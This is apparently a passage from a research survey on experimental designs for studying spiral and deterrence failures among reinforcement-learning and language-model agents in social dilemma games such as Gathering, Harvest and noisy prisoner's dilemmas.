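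Explaining the security dilemma may not help much either. Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma, including nuclear weapons and the ability to tell offensive arms from defensive ones. None readily reduced the threat people perceived. Both studies measured opinions in a real rivalry that respondents had seen in the news for years. An agent with no such history might be easier to persuade, though perhaps not a language model trained on the same news.

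### Walls, weapons and the order of moves

When a defender's arms can do only one thing, there is less for the opponent to misread. Abbink, in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, describes a 2001 experiment by Carter and Anderton in which the defender could build only fortifications. It moved first and chose how much to spend on them, *f*. The other player saw this and chose how much to spend on attacking, *a*ₒ. The defender kept this share of what it had produced:

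*f* / (*f* + θ*a*ₒ)

Here θ is how effective attacks are. If both sides spend 10, the defender keeps half when θ is 1 and a fifth when θ is 4. Theory predicted that attackers would not attack at low θ, would spend everything on attack at intermediate θ, and would both produce and attack at high θ. More than half of all observations matched the prediction exactly. Attackers, who moved second, chose the best reply 86% of the time.

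This is a good test of deterrence, because the attacker can see exactly what it faces. But, as in the attacker-defender contests, the opponent has nothing to fear. The spiral half of the crossover needs arms that look the same whether the owner means to attack or defend, like the rockets of Abbink and colleagues. The experimenter can then program the defender to use them only in defence.

The defender should arm or concede first, and the opponent should have time to observe that choice before it can attack. If the delay is too long, the opponent may forget the signal, but if it can attack while the defender is still building arms, it may do so to stop the defender from finishing.

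### Changing the signal alone

Arms that can be used for either attack or defense create the main confound in these experiments. They change both what the opponent thinks of the defender and what each side would gain or lose in a fight. The change in gains and losses alone can produce the entire crossover.

Suppose the defender acquires arms while the two opponents from the worked example keep their beliefs at the conciliatory values, a 0.05 chance that the defender strikes first and a 0.1 chance that it resists. The arms quadruple the damage that a surprise attack would do to the opponent, raising *l* from 4 to 16 for the security-seeking type and from 0.5 to 2 for the greedy one. They also protect the defender's goods, cutting the gain from a successful raid, *g*, by 40%.

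| Opponent | Defender | Restraint pays | Attack pays | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | Unarmed | 0.75 | 0.40 | Restraint |
| Security-seeking | Armed | 0.15 | 0.22 | Attack |
| Greedy | Unarmed | 0.925 | 1.30 | Attack |
| Greedy | Armed | 0.85 | 0.76 | Restraint |

Both opponents make the same choices as in the original example, but the arms have not made either of them think the defender more hostile or more resolute. The security-seeking opponent attacks because even a one-in-twenty chance of a strike has become too dangerous, and the greedy one does not attack because there is less to gain. An experimenter who saw these attack rates and assumed that firmness had changed the opponents' beliefs about the defender would be wrong about both.

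Disabling the weapons but leaving them visible only partly solves the problem, because an opponent that learned when weapons worked will still expect to take heavy damage and carry off little. A better signal is something that never affects a fight, such as a banner. During training, defenders that fly the banner are more likely to strike first and to resist than those without it, but the damage from an attack and the goods a raider can carry off are the same for all defenders. The opponent can then learn that the banner predicts a defender's conduct but not the payoffs.

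The experimenter then freezes the opponent's policy and tests it against a defender that behaves identically with and without the banner. If the banner produces the crossover, changed expectations about the defender are enough to explain it. A second arm can change only capability, by giving the defender a wall that reduces what an attacker can take. Peaceful and dangerous defenders had this wall equally often in training, so it doesn't indicate which type the defender is. A third arm uses ordinary weapons, which change both capability and expectations. If the weapons change attack rates much more than the banner does, most of their effect probably comes from the payoffs.

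The defender should have to spend resources to fly the banner, or an opponent trained in a population of adaptive defenders will learn that anyone can fly it. International relations scholars call spending purely to send a signal a sunk cost. Altman and Quek (2024), as summarised on the University of Hong Kong page, found almost no clear-cut cases of states doing this. States usually prefer to spend on things that also improve their chances in a war. The signal-only arm is therefore useful for finding causes, but the weapons arm is the better guide to how arming works in practice.

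Opponents may also ignore the banner. In three experiments that Quek published in 2016, players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but the receiving players did not give way as the senders expected. The signal-only arm therefore needs its own manipulation check.

Arms can also change how their owner sees an opponent. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experimental evidence from the United States that people perceive more threat when their side's power is rising than when it is declining. A scripted defender has no such reaction, but one controlled by a language model might read its opponent differently once it is armed. Its warnings and readiness to retaliate would then change along with its weapons, even though the experimenter meant to change only the weapons.

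## Choosing an environment with scarcity and territory

To test walls, weapons and banners on learning agents, an experimenter needs a world where agents can hold, defend and lose something. Most ready-made worlds are grids where agents compete for apples and can fire a beam at each other. Agents in these worlds often attack each other when apples are scarce, but an experimenter can't tell from the attacks alone whether an agent was afraid, greedy or short of room.

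### Cooperation as a property of a policy

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects with a single move. In a grid world, an agent walks, turns, picks up apples and sometimes fires, and only the pattern over many steps amounts to cooperation or defection.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) named such games *sequential social dilemmas*. To decide whether a game is one, the experimenter picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy fires, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. The experimenter then pairs the policies to build a payoff table, as when measuring *g* and *l*. In a sequential social dilemma, mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection, being exploited,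 or taking turns exploiting each other. Players must also have a reason to defect, either greed or fear.

The experimenter also has to decide before the runs what pattern of behaviour counts as an attack, because a stray shot early in an episode is hardly one.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried the idea on two games that are now mainly of historical interest. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and an apple grows back a fixed time after a player takes it. Either player can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits take the other player out of the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to get more time alone with the apples.

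The players learned separately, each with a neural network that estimated the long-run reward of every action. Leibo and colleagues trained them for 40 million steps under different apple regrowth and removal times. They measured aggression as the number of times players fired, divided by the time both were in play. Players became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly, and also when a hit removed the victim for a long time. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

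Most of the payoff tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple. Fear came from the risk of facing an aggressive rival without firing back, because the rival kept removing the passive player, which never had the orchard to itself. Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had the orchard to itself some of the time.

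In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain capture distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within that distance. Leibo and colleagues counted the wolves present at each capture and found more joint hunting when the team bonus was larger and the capture distance wider. Some pairs met first and hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

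Wolfpack players have no weapon, so the game cannot produce either kind of failure, but comparing it with Gathering is useful. A larger neural network made players more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A firing rate therefore partly measures how well an agent can aim. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Both opponent types in a crossover experiment need the same network, discount factor and amount of training, or a difference in skill could be mistaken for a difference in goals.

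### Why removal time raises greed and fear together

Leibo and colleagues treated the removal time as the cost of conflict, but it also determines the attacker's gain, because the attacker can collect apples without competition from the victim during that time. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples per step, that two agents share whatever grows, and that a hit removes the victim for 25 steps.

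| Apples grown per step | Each agent's share per step | Gain from removing the rival | Loss from being removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When apples are plentiful, an agent gains nothing by removing its neighbour, because it is already collecting as fast as it can. That matches Gathering, where even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. As apples get scarcer, the gain from removing a neighbour rises and the loss from being removed falls until they are equal. Doubling the removal time doubles both. If agents fire more when the removal time is longer, they may be more tempted by the apples or more worried about losing their own, and the firing rate does not distinguish between the two.

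Knowing a player's motive would still not be enough to identify either failure, because both begin with one player misreading another. Players in Gathering that shoot each other over scarce apples may not have misread anything, because their rivals do take apples and often shoot.

### Agents that hold territory

Later in 2017, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put 12 agents in the orchard game that later researchers developed into Harvest. Apples grow back faster when more of them hang nearby. A hit removes the victim from the game for 25 steps, and neither the attacker nor the victim gains or loses points directly.

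Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered, ate the apples they found and learned not to use the beam. Then they became so good at harvesting that they depleted the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned that, when apples were very scarce, they could keep a rival from the last ones by shooting it. They then began shooting when apples were more plentiful too, and harvests recovered.

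The recovery came from the shooting, because each hit removed an agent from the orchard for 25 steps and let the others harvest without stripping it. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a version of Harvest in which apples cannot grow back on a tile where an agent is standing, so even an idle agent lowers the harvest. Shooting that agent relieves crowding, whatever it intended to do.

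Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of 12 agents. That agent settled in a small part of the map, kept the others out, and harvested its patch without exhausting it. The unarmed agents stripped most of the rest and collected fewer apples than the armed agent. The armed agent would look aggressive if judged only by its beam use, but its shots also protected the only well-kept patch on the map.

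They then armed every agent and compared maps with the same apples in the same places. Each region had one entrance in the first map, three in the second, and no walls in the third. Rewards were more unequal where regions were easier to close off, because the first agent to learn to exclude others could keep a rich patch for itself. These maps are close to what a crossover experiment needs, since they vary how easily agents can defend a patch but keep the supply of apples the same. But a patch that is easier to hold is also more worth seizing, so the walls affect greed as well as safety.

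### Melting Pot and SocialJax

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent games for testing how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. The first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), included two games about territory. In Territory: Open, nine players earn rewards by colouring parts of the map to claim them. A player hit by another's beam is out for the rest of the episode, and everything it had claimed becomes neutral again. In Territory: Rooms, players start in separate rooms that suggest a natural division, but they can break through the walls, which destroys part of the resource for good.

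Claiming and shooting are separate actions in these games, which is an improvement on Gathering. But the penalty for being hit is so large that players with almost any motive have a strong reason to shoot first. One hit can clear a player's whole territory, so a player might shoot first from fear of losing everything or from greed for a rival's territory.

The developers explain that a single invasion in Territory: Rooms can "spiral out of control". A player that invades its neighbour leaves its own room unguarded, so a third player finds that room worth invading and leaves its own room empty too. This is not a spiral failure in the sense used here, because nobody has mistaken a defensive move for an attack. It is not a deterrence failure either, because the invaders are right that the rooms are undefended.

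*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) comes closer to providing known opponent types. In one of its games, Commons Harvest: Closed, apples grow in rooms with a single entrance that one player can guard. The agents under test meet either "pacifist" bots, which never fire, or bots that fire when they get the chance. The pacifists also strip the apples, while the bots that fire harvest sustainably, so an agent that shoots a pacifist at the door may only be protecting its trees. For a cleaner comparison, the two kinds of bot should differ only in whether they attack.

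SocialJax, the faster suite by Guo and colleagues, includes this game and two other versions of Harvest, but none of the Territory games. Its payoff measurements show "fear" in all three Harvest games, a label an experimenter could easily misunderstand. Defecting in these games means harvesting selfishly, so the fear is of being left with a bare orchard, and the measurements are little evidence of fear of attack. The suite measures cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. That number rises when agents show restraint, but also when they stop harvesting, and it does not record who fired at whom.

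### Results from 2026

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program to play Gathering instead of playing it directly. All ten players ran the same program, which the model revised three times using feedback on its performance. When the feedback was only the average reward, one representative program divided the map into strips but also fired whenever one more hit would remove a rival, chased wounded rivals within eight cells, and fired first at anyone within two cells. When the feedback also reported efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, one program gave each player the area it could reach first and never fired.

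The apple supply was the same in both cases, so scarcity alone cannot explain the difference in aggression. The total harvest was also almost identical with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 4.58 apples per step with reward-only feedback and 4.59 with the fuller feedback. Programs like these also make diagnosis easier because anyone can read the condition that triggers a shot. In the combative program, the first shot depended on distance, regardless of whether the rival had done anything threatening.

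*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight language models in an orchard with hidden rules. Teams of five played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. A hit sent the victim back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps but did not change anyone's score. Every team eventually exhausted the orchard. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it going much longer than the others by waiting for apples to regrow, but from the third trial almost all of those agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because others would take the apples anyway. When one Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as fast as it did for the other models.

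That Claude agent was right that its partners stripped the patches. In a note from another episode, it named the worst offender and wrote that zapping that agent "once or twice did not stop it". The Claude agent seems to have fired to protect the orchard, but a count of zaps would not distinguish its shots from a robber's. The study analysed harvests, equality and how long the orchard lasted, and did not sort the shots by motive.

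*OpenSocialJax* would make such sorting easier because with every move an agent has to state a reason, a mode such as "harvest" or "zap", and a target. Stated reasons can mislead, but the experimenter can compare them with what the agent had just seen.

Scarcity can also have effects unrelated to rivalry. In *The Energy Society* (2026), language-model agents spend energy to do jobs that earn energy, and the researchers cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small ones lasted throughout and remained efficient. Two agents did better than before in the cooperative setting, perhaps because a shorter list made good jobs easier to find. Removing half the apple trees similarly makes the map simpler, so slowing the regrowth on all the trees is a cleaner treatment.

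### Making the world diagnostic

In an ordinary orchard, an agent may fire its beam to rob another agent, to defend a patch or to thin out a crowd. An experimenter can separate these motives by changing the environment, starting with two rooms joined by a corridor, one for the opponent and one for the defender. Each room has its own apples and a single door. Neither agent's harvest affects how fast the other's apples grow, so crowding is no longer a reason to shoot.

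In Harvest, shooting is the only way to keep a visitor out, so defence and attack look the same. Adding a fence would give agents a way to defend themselves without attacking. The fence blocks the entrance to an agent's own territory, takes some harvesting time to build and cannot hurt anyone, much like the blue button in the first-strike experiments with people. If an opponent attacks when no fence is available but builds one instead when it can, it was probably protecting itself. The fence should be optional and missing from some runs. If it were always available, quick to build and fully effective, an opponent that attacks only to protect itself would never need to attack, and the spiral failure would not appear.

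The experimenter can vary how safely the opponent holds its own patch by widening the door to its room or adding entrances, while leaving the defender's room unchanged. This design borrows from the maps of Perolat and colleagues but avoids their confound, because the defender's apples stay equally easy to seize. An opponent that attacks only when its own room is hard to guard is probably afraid, while one that attacks just as often from a secure room is more likely to be after the defender's apples.

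Gathering uses one removal time for both players, but an experimenter could vary scarcity separately from vulnerability by using two. With the numbers in the bottom row of the earlier table, suppose that a hit removes the opponent for 100 steps and the defender for 10. The opponent loses 10 apples if the defender hits it and gains 1 by hitting the defender. Swapping the removal times makes the loss 1 apple and the gain 10. In both versions, a hit should disable the defender's beam for 100 steps, or striking first would hardly protect the opponent.

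Scarcity can change an opponent's type. Say a security-seeking opponent can harvest 10 apples in its own room or spend the same time raiding the defender for 5. A successful raid is worth half as much as peace, so *g* is 0.5. If a drought halves the opponent's harvest but not the defender's store, *g* rises to 1, and a worse drought makes the opponent greedy without any change to its reward function. Halving both the harvest and the store keeps *g* at 0.5. The experimenter should decide whether the drought affects one side or both, and measure *g* and *l* again at each level of supply.

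The log should show who intruded first, which the usual summary measures leave out. Perolat and colleagues, for example, define *peace* as the average number of agents in play at each step. In a 1,000-step episode with 12 agents, peace is 11.7 whether each agent is out once for 25 steps or one agent is out 12 times for 25 steps each and the others never are. The log should therefore record every entry into another agent's room, every apple taken there and every shot, including misses, along with what the target had done beforehand.

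| What the log shows | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Target is in the shooter's room, taking apples | Defence of the patch |
| Shooter enters the target's room, fires and takes apples | Robbery |
| Shooter fires at an armed target, takes nothing and goes home | Fear |
| Shooter fires in a shared, crowded area | Relief of crowding, or a stray shot |

These interpretations are guesses about motive, since a greedy agent can try to rob a room and still leave with nothing. They are most useful for spotting runs where the environment is not working as planned, such as when most shots happen in the corridor. To show that a motive rested on a misreading, the experimenter still needs the crossed design and the correct-beliefs arm.

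### Grid worlds and matrix games

A matrix game gives the experimenter exact control over payoffs. In a grid world, the payoffs depend on what the agents learn. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) found this with a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. Two agents got 25 points each for reaching the stag together, 2 for a plant, and −1 for meeting the stag alone. The study used eight versions of the game, which differed only in whether the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movements were fixed or random.

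In three of the four versions where the stag moved at random, agents almost always settled for plants, earning about 4 points between them out of a possible 50. In the other five versions, they usually learned to hunt together at least some of the time. Yasir and colleagues then trained agents in the three difficult versions with no reward for plants. When they put the reward back, the agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more.

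Those three versions still had the payoffs of a stag hunt. In the most random one, two trained hunters earned about 8.4 points each and two trained foragers about 1.9. Given the full payoff table, an agent choosing between the two policies should hunt unless it thinks its partner is more than about 80% likely to forage. Agents that learned from scratch foraged anyway. The moving stag was hard to catch while both agents were still learning, which is a more likely cause than the mistrust an observer might infer. After that, each was right to expect the other to forage.

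The same thing could happen in a crossover experiment if a firm defender's wall makes the map harder to navigate. Putting a useless wall of the same size in the other conditions guards against this.

Grid worlds are worth the trouble because, unlike in a matrix game, an agent can see another approaching and respond before it arrives, can fail to notice an intrusion, and has to learn how to attack as well as whether to. Gathering and Wolfpack both become prisoner's dilemmas when reduced to payoff tables, yet a larger network had opposite effects in the two games, which no one would have predicted from the payoff tables alone.

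Reinforcement-learning agents train quickly in SocialJax, but language-model agents are much slower because each one needs a call to the model at every step. An episode of *OpenSocialJax* can take 10,000 calls, and each model played only three episodes in each environment. Three episodes are too few to estimate attack rates in four or more conditions, so a language-model experiment should usually begin with a matrix game or a short text version of the two rooms.

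| | Matrix game | Two-room grid world | Large suite such as Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Exact payoffs | Payoffs need measuring after training | Many features change at once |
| **Cost** | Very low | Hours on one graphics processor | Hundreds of processors or long training times |
| **Realism** | Only the decision itself | Distance, delay, aiming and intrusion | Also crowds and unfamiliar partners |
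| **Best use** | Checking that the payoffs allow a crossover | The main experiment with reinforcement-learning agents | Testing whether the result holds elsewhere |

If the crossover appears in the matrix game but not in the two rooms, the experimenter should check whether the opponents can aim, find the door, and tell a closed fence from an open one before concluding anything about their beliefs.

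## Hiding and revealing intentions

An opponent can see a defender fire a shot without knowing whether the defender meant to. Experimenters can create this doubt with *execution noise*, a fixed chance that the program replaces an agent's intended move with another. A defender that never means to strike first will then sometimes do so by accident, and one that means to resist an attack will sometimes give way.

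Either accident can start a conflict, because the opponent may mistake a stray shot for hostility or an accidental failure to resist for weakness. The program records the intended move as well as the executed one, so it can show the opponent both. Comparing runs in which the opponent sees the intended move with runs in which it doesn't shows how many conflicts depend on misread accidents.

### How much one hostile move reveals

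Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the other player means to cooperate, and noise flips one move in eight. It then sees a defection, which could have come about in two ways:

- the other player meant to cooperate and noise flipped the move: 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125;
- the other player meant to defect and the move went through: 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.0875.

The chance that the defection was an accident is 0.1125 / (0.1125 + 0.0875) = 0.5625. With a prior of 0.8 instead of 0.9, it would be 0.36. If the other player defects twice and had the same intention in both rounds, the chance that both defections were accidents is about 0.16 with the 0.9 prior.

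The same calculation applies to resolve. If a greedy opponent is 90% sure the defender means to resist and then sees it give way, the opponent should still think an accident is slightly more likely than weakness.

A player may attack even if it believes the other player's hostile move was probably an accident. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's simple security dilemma, with *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, a player stays peaceful only if it thinks the chance of hostile intent is at most one third. After the defection above, that chance is 0.4375, so a player that expects the intention to last will attack.

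### Showing players the intended move

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested what happens when people can see each other's intentions. Their 338 participants at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8, depending on the session. In the noisy conditions, the computer flipped one move in eight. Some players saw only their partner's executed move, while others also saw the intended move. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last four games of each session.

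| Condition | Cooperating gives the partner 3 points | Cooperating gives the partner 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Noise, intentions shown | 60% | 75% |
| No noise | 49% | 78% |

Players who saw their partners' intentions cooperated significantly more than those who didn't, and about as much as players in games without noise. When a partner's intended and executed moves differed, people responded to the intended one 82% of the time. Rand and colleagues estimated that most players ignored accidental outcomes altogether, 77% at the lower benefit and 69% at the higher one.

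The others also considered outcomes. At the lower benefit, about 15% were punitive, counting a partner as cooperative only if the partner both meant to cooperate and did. At the higher benefit, about 19% were tolerant, retaliating only if the partner both meant to defect and did. An agent that sees intentions may therefore still punish accidents, especially when cooperation brings less benefit.

Showing players each other's intentions also changed which strategies were worth playing, so the jump from 32% to 60% does not cleanly measure how many misreadings the information cleared up. With hidden intentions and the lower benefit, the only equilibrium is for both players always to defect, because any strategy that punishes cheats enough also punishes too many accidents. Once players can see intentions, cooperation becomes sustainable. The researchers estimate that always defecting earned the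 most when intentions were hidden, but that the best conditional cooperators earned about a third more than players who always defected when intentions were visible. A scripted defender avoids this problem, because it behaves the same way whatever the opponent can see.

The data for hidden intentions came from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, so the two studies are not independent. That experiment, reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), also varied the amount of noise. At the highest benefit, people cooperated 78% of the time without noise, 82% when the computer flipped one move in 16, and 59% when it flipped one in eight. The lower noise level did not reduce cooperation because people made allowances for it. After a partner's first defection, 42% of cooperators kept cooperating in the game without noise, 77% at the lower noise level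 and 66% at the higher one. Many said afterwards that they had given the partner the benefit of the doubt. A 2016 replication was successful, according to the entry of the same title in FORRT's atlas of replications.

Waiting for a second defection fits the arithmetic above, but the greater leniency at the lower noise level does not, at least with a fixed prior, because a defection is more likely to be deliberate when accidents are rarer. Perhaps people in the game with less noise trusted their partners more to begin with.

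The way noise is described also affects how intentional an outcome seems. In an online follow-up with 96 people, Rand and colleagues described the same noise either as the computer sometimes changing a player's choice or as a lottery between outcomes. On a seven-point scale, people rated a bad outcome as less intentional under the first description (2.27) than under the second (3.33). An experimenter who describes noise to a language model should keep the wording the same in every condition.

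### Claims and clues

Telling someone that you meant well is much weaker than proving it. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, ran a similar game with 312 people in Nottingham, using the same continuation chance and noise. Players never saw their partner's intended move, but in some sessions they sent a message with every move saying which move they had chosen. Noise could flip the move but not the message, and players could lie.

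In the experiment by Arechar and colleagues, messages raised first-round cooperation from 47% to 60% when cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost, but lowered it from 39% to 28% when it gave only one and a half times the cost. At the lower ratio, showing the true intention raised first-round cooperation from 54% to 75% in the experiment by Rand and colleagues. Most messages in Arechar's experiment were honest, though most people lied at least once, and people lied more when cooperation was worth less. Arechar and colleagues suggest that a promise to cooperate isn't credible when there is little reason to keep it, and that it may make players more suspicious.

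The environment should report the defender's intended move. If the defender reports it, the opponent has to decide whether to believe the report, and the experiment tests reassurance.

Partial evidence of intentions may not help either. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, gave players noisy signals of each other's moves, each wrong one time in five. In one treatment, two players who made the same choice always received matching signals, so a player who had cooperated and saw the signals differ knew that the partner had defected. More than half of the players used this clue, but cooperation was no higher than in a treatment without it. Most of those who used it stopped cooperating for good at the first mismatch, while players without the clue were more lenient. Better information about intentions can help players forgive accidents, but it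 can also remove the doubt that kept them from retaliating.

### An agent that infers intent

Most learning agents treat the executed moves as the state of the game. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built one that treats them as evidence about a hidden state, which is what both players meant to do. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent does four things:

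1. It predicts what its partner meant to do, using what it has learned about how the partner responds.
2. It sees the executed moves and corrects the prediction, using the known noise level.
3. It adds the result to its running counts of how the partner behaves, from which it periodically revises its model.
4. It chooses its next move by looking several rounds ahead, weighing the expected payoff against what the move would teach it about the partner.

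Mahadew and Shock compared it with an agent that learned in the same way but took executed moves at face value.

For a single observation, the forgiveness rule is short. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner means to cooperate, and ε the noise level. The agent attributes a defection to noise if *p* is greater than 1 − ε. With noise of one in eight, *p* has to exceed 0.875, so an agent with a prior of 0.9 forgives. Over a window of *h* rounds, the largest number of defections that the agent attributes to noise is

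*k*\* = ½ × (*h* + ln(*p*ʰ / (1 − *p*ʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)), rounded down.

The value starts at half of the window. The second term raises or lowers it depending on the odds that the partner intends to cooperate in every round of the window, and this adjustment is smaller when each observation is more reliable.

When two of these agents played each other, cooperation collapsed between noise levels of 0.10 and 0.15.

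| Noise | Estimated chance that the partner means to cooperate (*p*) | Chance that it does so for five rounds (*p*⁵) | Defections forgiven in five rounds | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.790 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.614 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.255 | 2 | 25% |

The collapse happened because agents meant to defect more often. Noise alone does not explain it, since two agents that always meant to cooperate would still both do so in about 72% of rounds at a noise level of 0.15. The agents also did not become worse at telling accidents from hostility, since they could forgive two defections in five at every noise level. Instead, a run of accidents convinces one agent that the other is hostile, and it retaliates on purpose. The partner correctly reads this as deliberate and retaliates too. Both add these defections to their counts, which lowers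 *p* and makes the next retaliation more likely.

Such a spiral starts with a misreading, but later each agent is right that the other means to defect. An experimenter who examines their beliefs only at the end will therefore find them accurate and miss the mistake that started the conflict.

Learning speed also affects cooperation. In preliminary runs at a noise level of 0.05, agents that planned five rounds ahead cooperated in 82% of rounds if they revised their model of the partner every 50 rounds, but in only 16% if they revised it every five. Frequent revision makes an agent overreact to a few accidents, so both opponent types in a crossover experiment should revise their models at the same rate.

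Against tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move, the intent-inferring agent did better than the comparison agent until the noise reached 0.25, and cooperation didn't collapse. Tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule, so the agent's suspicions could not make tit-for-tat more hostile. The advantage may be small, since both agents scored 2.57 points per round at a noise level of 0.10 in shorter preliminary runs with the settings chosen for the main experiment.

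Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move scored well and switches if it did not. Against this partner, mutual cooperation collapsed for both agents at any level of noise, yet their scores stayed high. A player that always defects against win-stay lose-shift earns 5 points in one round and 1 in the next, for an average of 3, the same as mutual cooperation. The agents had learned to exploit their partner, and the forgiving one did slightly worse because it took longer to start defecting. A low cooperation rate can therefore result from a spiral with one partner and from successful exploitation with another.

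Two features of the study limit what it implies for spiral failures. First, Mahadew and Shock gave the intent-inferring agent the true noise level and gave the comparison agent nothing equivalent, and they note that a comparison agent with a prior suited to the noise recovers much of the advantage. Second, the prisoner's dilemma makes both players greedy. In a stag hunt, where players are security-seeking, neither kind of agent collapsed suddenly, and inferring intent made little difference. But that stag hunt was mild. With its payoffs rescaled, *g* and *l* are both 0.5, so a player should hunt the stag unless it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to desert. If *l* were 4 instead, as for the security-seeking opponent in the worked example, that threshold would be about 11%, and an agent that mistook an accident for hostility would be much more likely to attack.

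### Conflicts that outlast the accident

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study how one accident affects a long relationship between players that would both prefer peace. In their repeated security dilemma, the players take turns moving first. The second player responds after seeing the first move, but a peaceful move sometimes looks hostile. Each player is normal or bad, as in the one-shot game, and keeps its type throughout. The players care only about the current round, so they never make a peaceful move just to test the other side.

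Suppose each player has a 10% chance of being bad, one peaceful move in 20 looks hostile, and *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1. A normal player then opens peacefully if it thinks the other is less than about 47% likely to be bad. The effect of a misperception depends on what the players can see and remember.

If each player can see how its moves look to the other, they eventually reach peace. Suppose A moves peacefully but B sees an attack. A knows about the mistake, so it doesn't hold B's hostile response against B and keeps making peaceful moves until B sees one correctly.

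If each player sees only its own signals, they can fall into a permanent trap. After seeing what looks like an attack by A in the first round, B thinks A is 69% likely to be bad, so it opens the next round with an attack. A does not know what B saw. It allows that B may have misperceived the first move, or that it may have misperceived the second itself, but it still thinks B is 53% likely to be bad. That is above the limit, so A attacks in the third round. B learns nothing from this attack, because it would expect one from either type of A, and neither player tries peace again.

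If players remember only the latest opening move, conflict comes in cycles. Each extra round adds another chance of an accident, which makes a hostile move weaker evidence that the other player is bad. In this example, the chance that the other player is bad falls to 44% after three rounds, so the player that opens the fourth round tries peace whatever it has just seen, and the cycle starts again.

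Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the cycles to dispute Kydd's conclusion, drawn from one-shot models, that conflicts between security-seekers should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. They argue that when misperceptions are rare, each one is more convincing, so the conflict it starts lasts longer. If the misperception rate in the example above falls from one in 20 to one in 100, the players take 12 rounds to try peace again instead of three. The table shows what share of the rounds with a hostile move involve two normal players.

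| Chance that a peaceful move looks hostile | Players meet once | Players meet repeatedly and remember one move |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 29% |
| 1% | 4% | 21% |

As misperceptions become rarer still, the share falls toward zero when the players meet once, but only to about 19% when they meet repeatedly. Kydd and his critics can both be right about the settings they study. Which of them is right about learning agents depends on how much history an agent can use and whether it knows how its own moves looked to the other player, both of which experimenters control.

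### Choosing what to reveal

An experimenter can compare three versions of the same run. In the first, the opponent sees only executed moves. In the second, the program also shows it the defender's intended move after each round. In the third, the program tells it the defender's type at the start, for example that the defender gains little from taking what others have. Revealing the type differs from the correct-beliefs arm, where the program tells the opponent how often the defender strikes and resists, because a security-seeking defender can still resist weakly.

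The comparison helps identify the cause of the conflict. If the conflict ends when the opponent can see the defender's intended moves, the opponent was probably misreading accidents. If it ends only when the opponent learns the defender's type, the opponent probably distrusted the defender from the start. If neither ends it, the opponent may doubt the defender's resolve or have good reason to attack.

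Revealing intentions should remove spiral failures because a security-seeking opponent attacks only out of fear, and the defender in the basic design never means to strike first. But learning the truth can also embolden a greedy opponent. Suppose the defender in the worked example has a firm posture, so the opponent thinks the defender has a 0.3 chance of striking first and a 0.6 chance of resisting an attack. The table shows what each type of opponent does before and after it learns the defender's real intentions, for a defender that resists seven attacks in ten and for one that resists one in ten.

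| Opponent | Intentions hidden | Revealed, defender resists 7 in 10 | Revealed, defender resists 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | Attack | Restraint | Restraint |
| Greedy | Restraint | Restraint | Attack |

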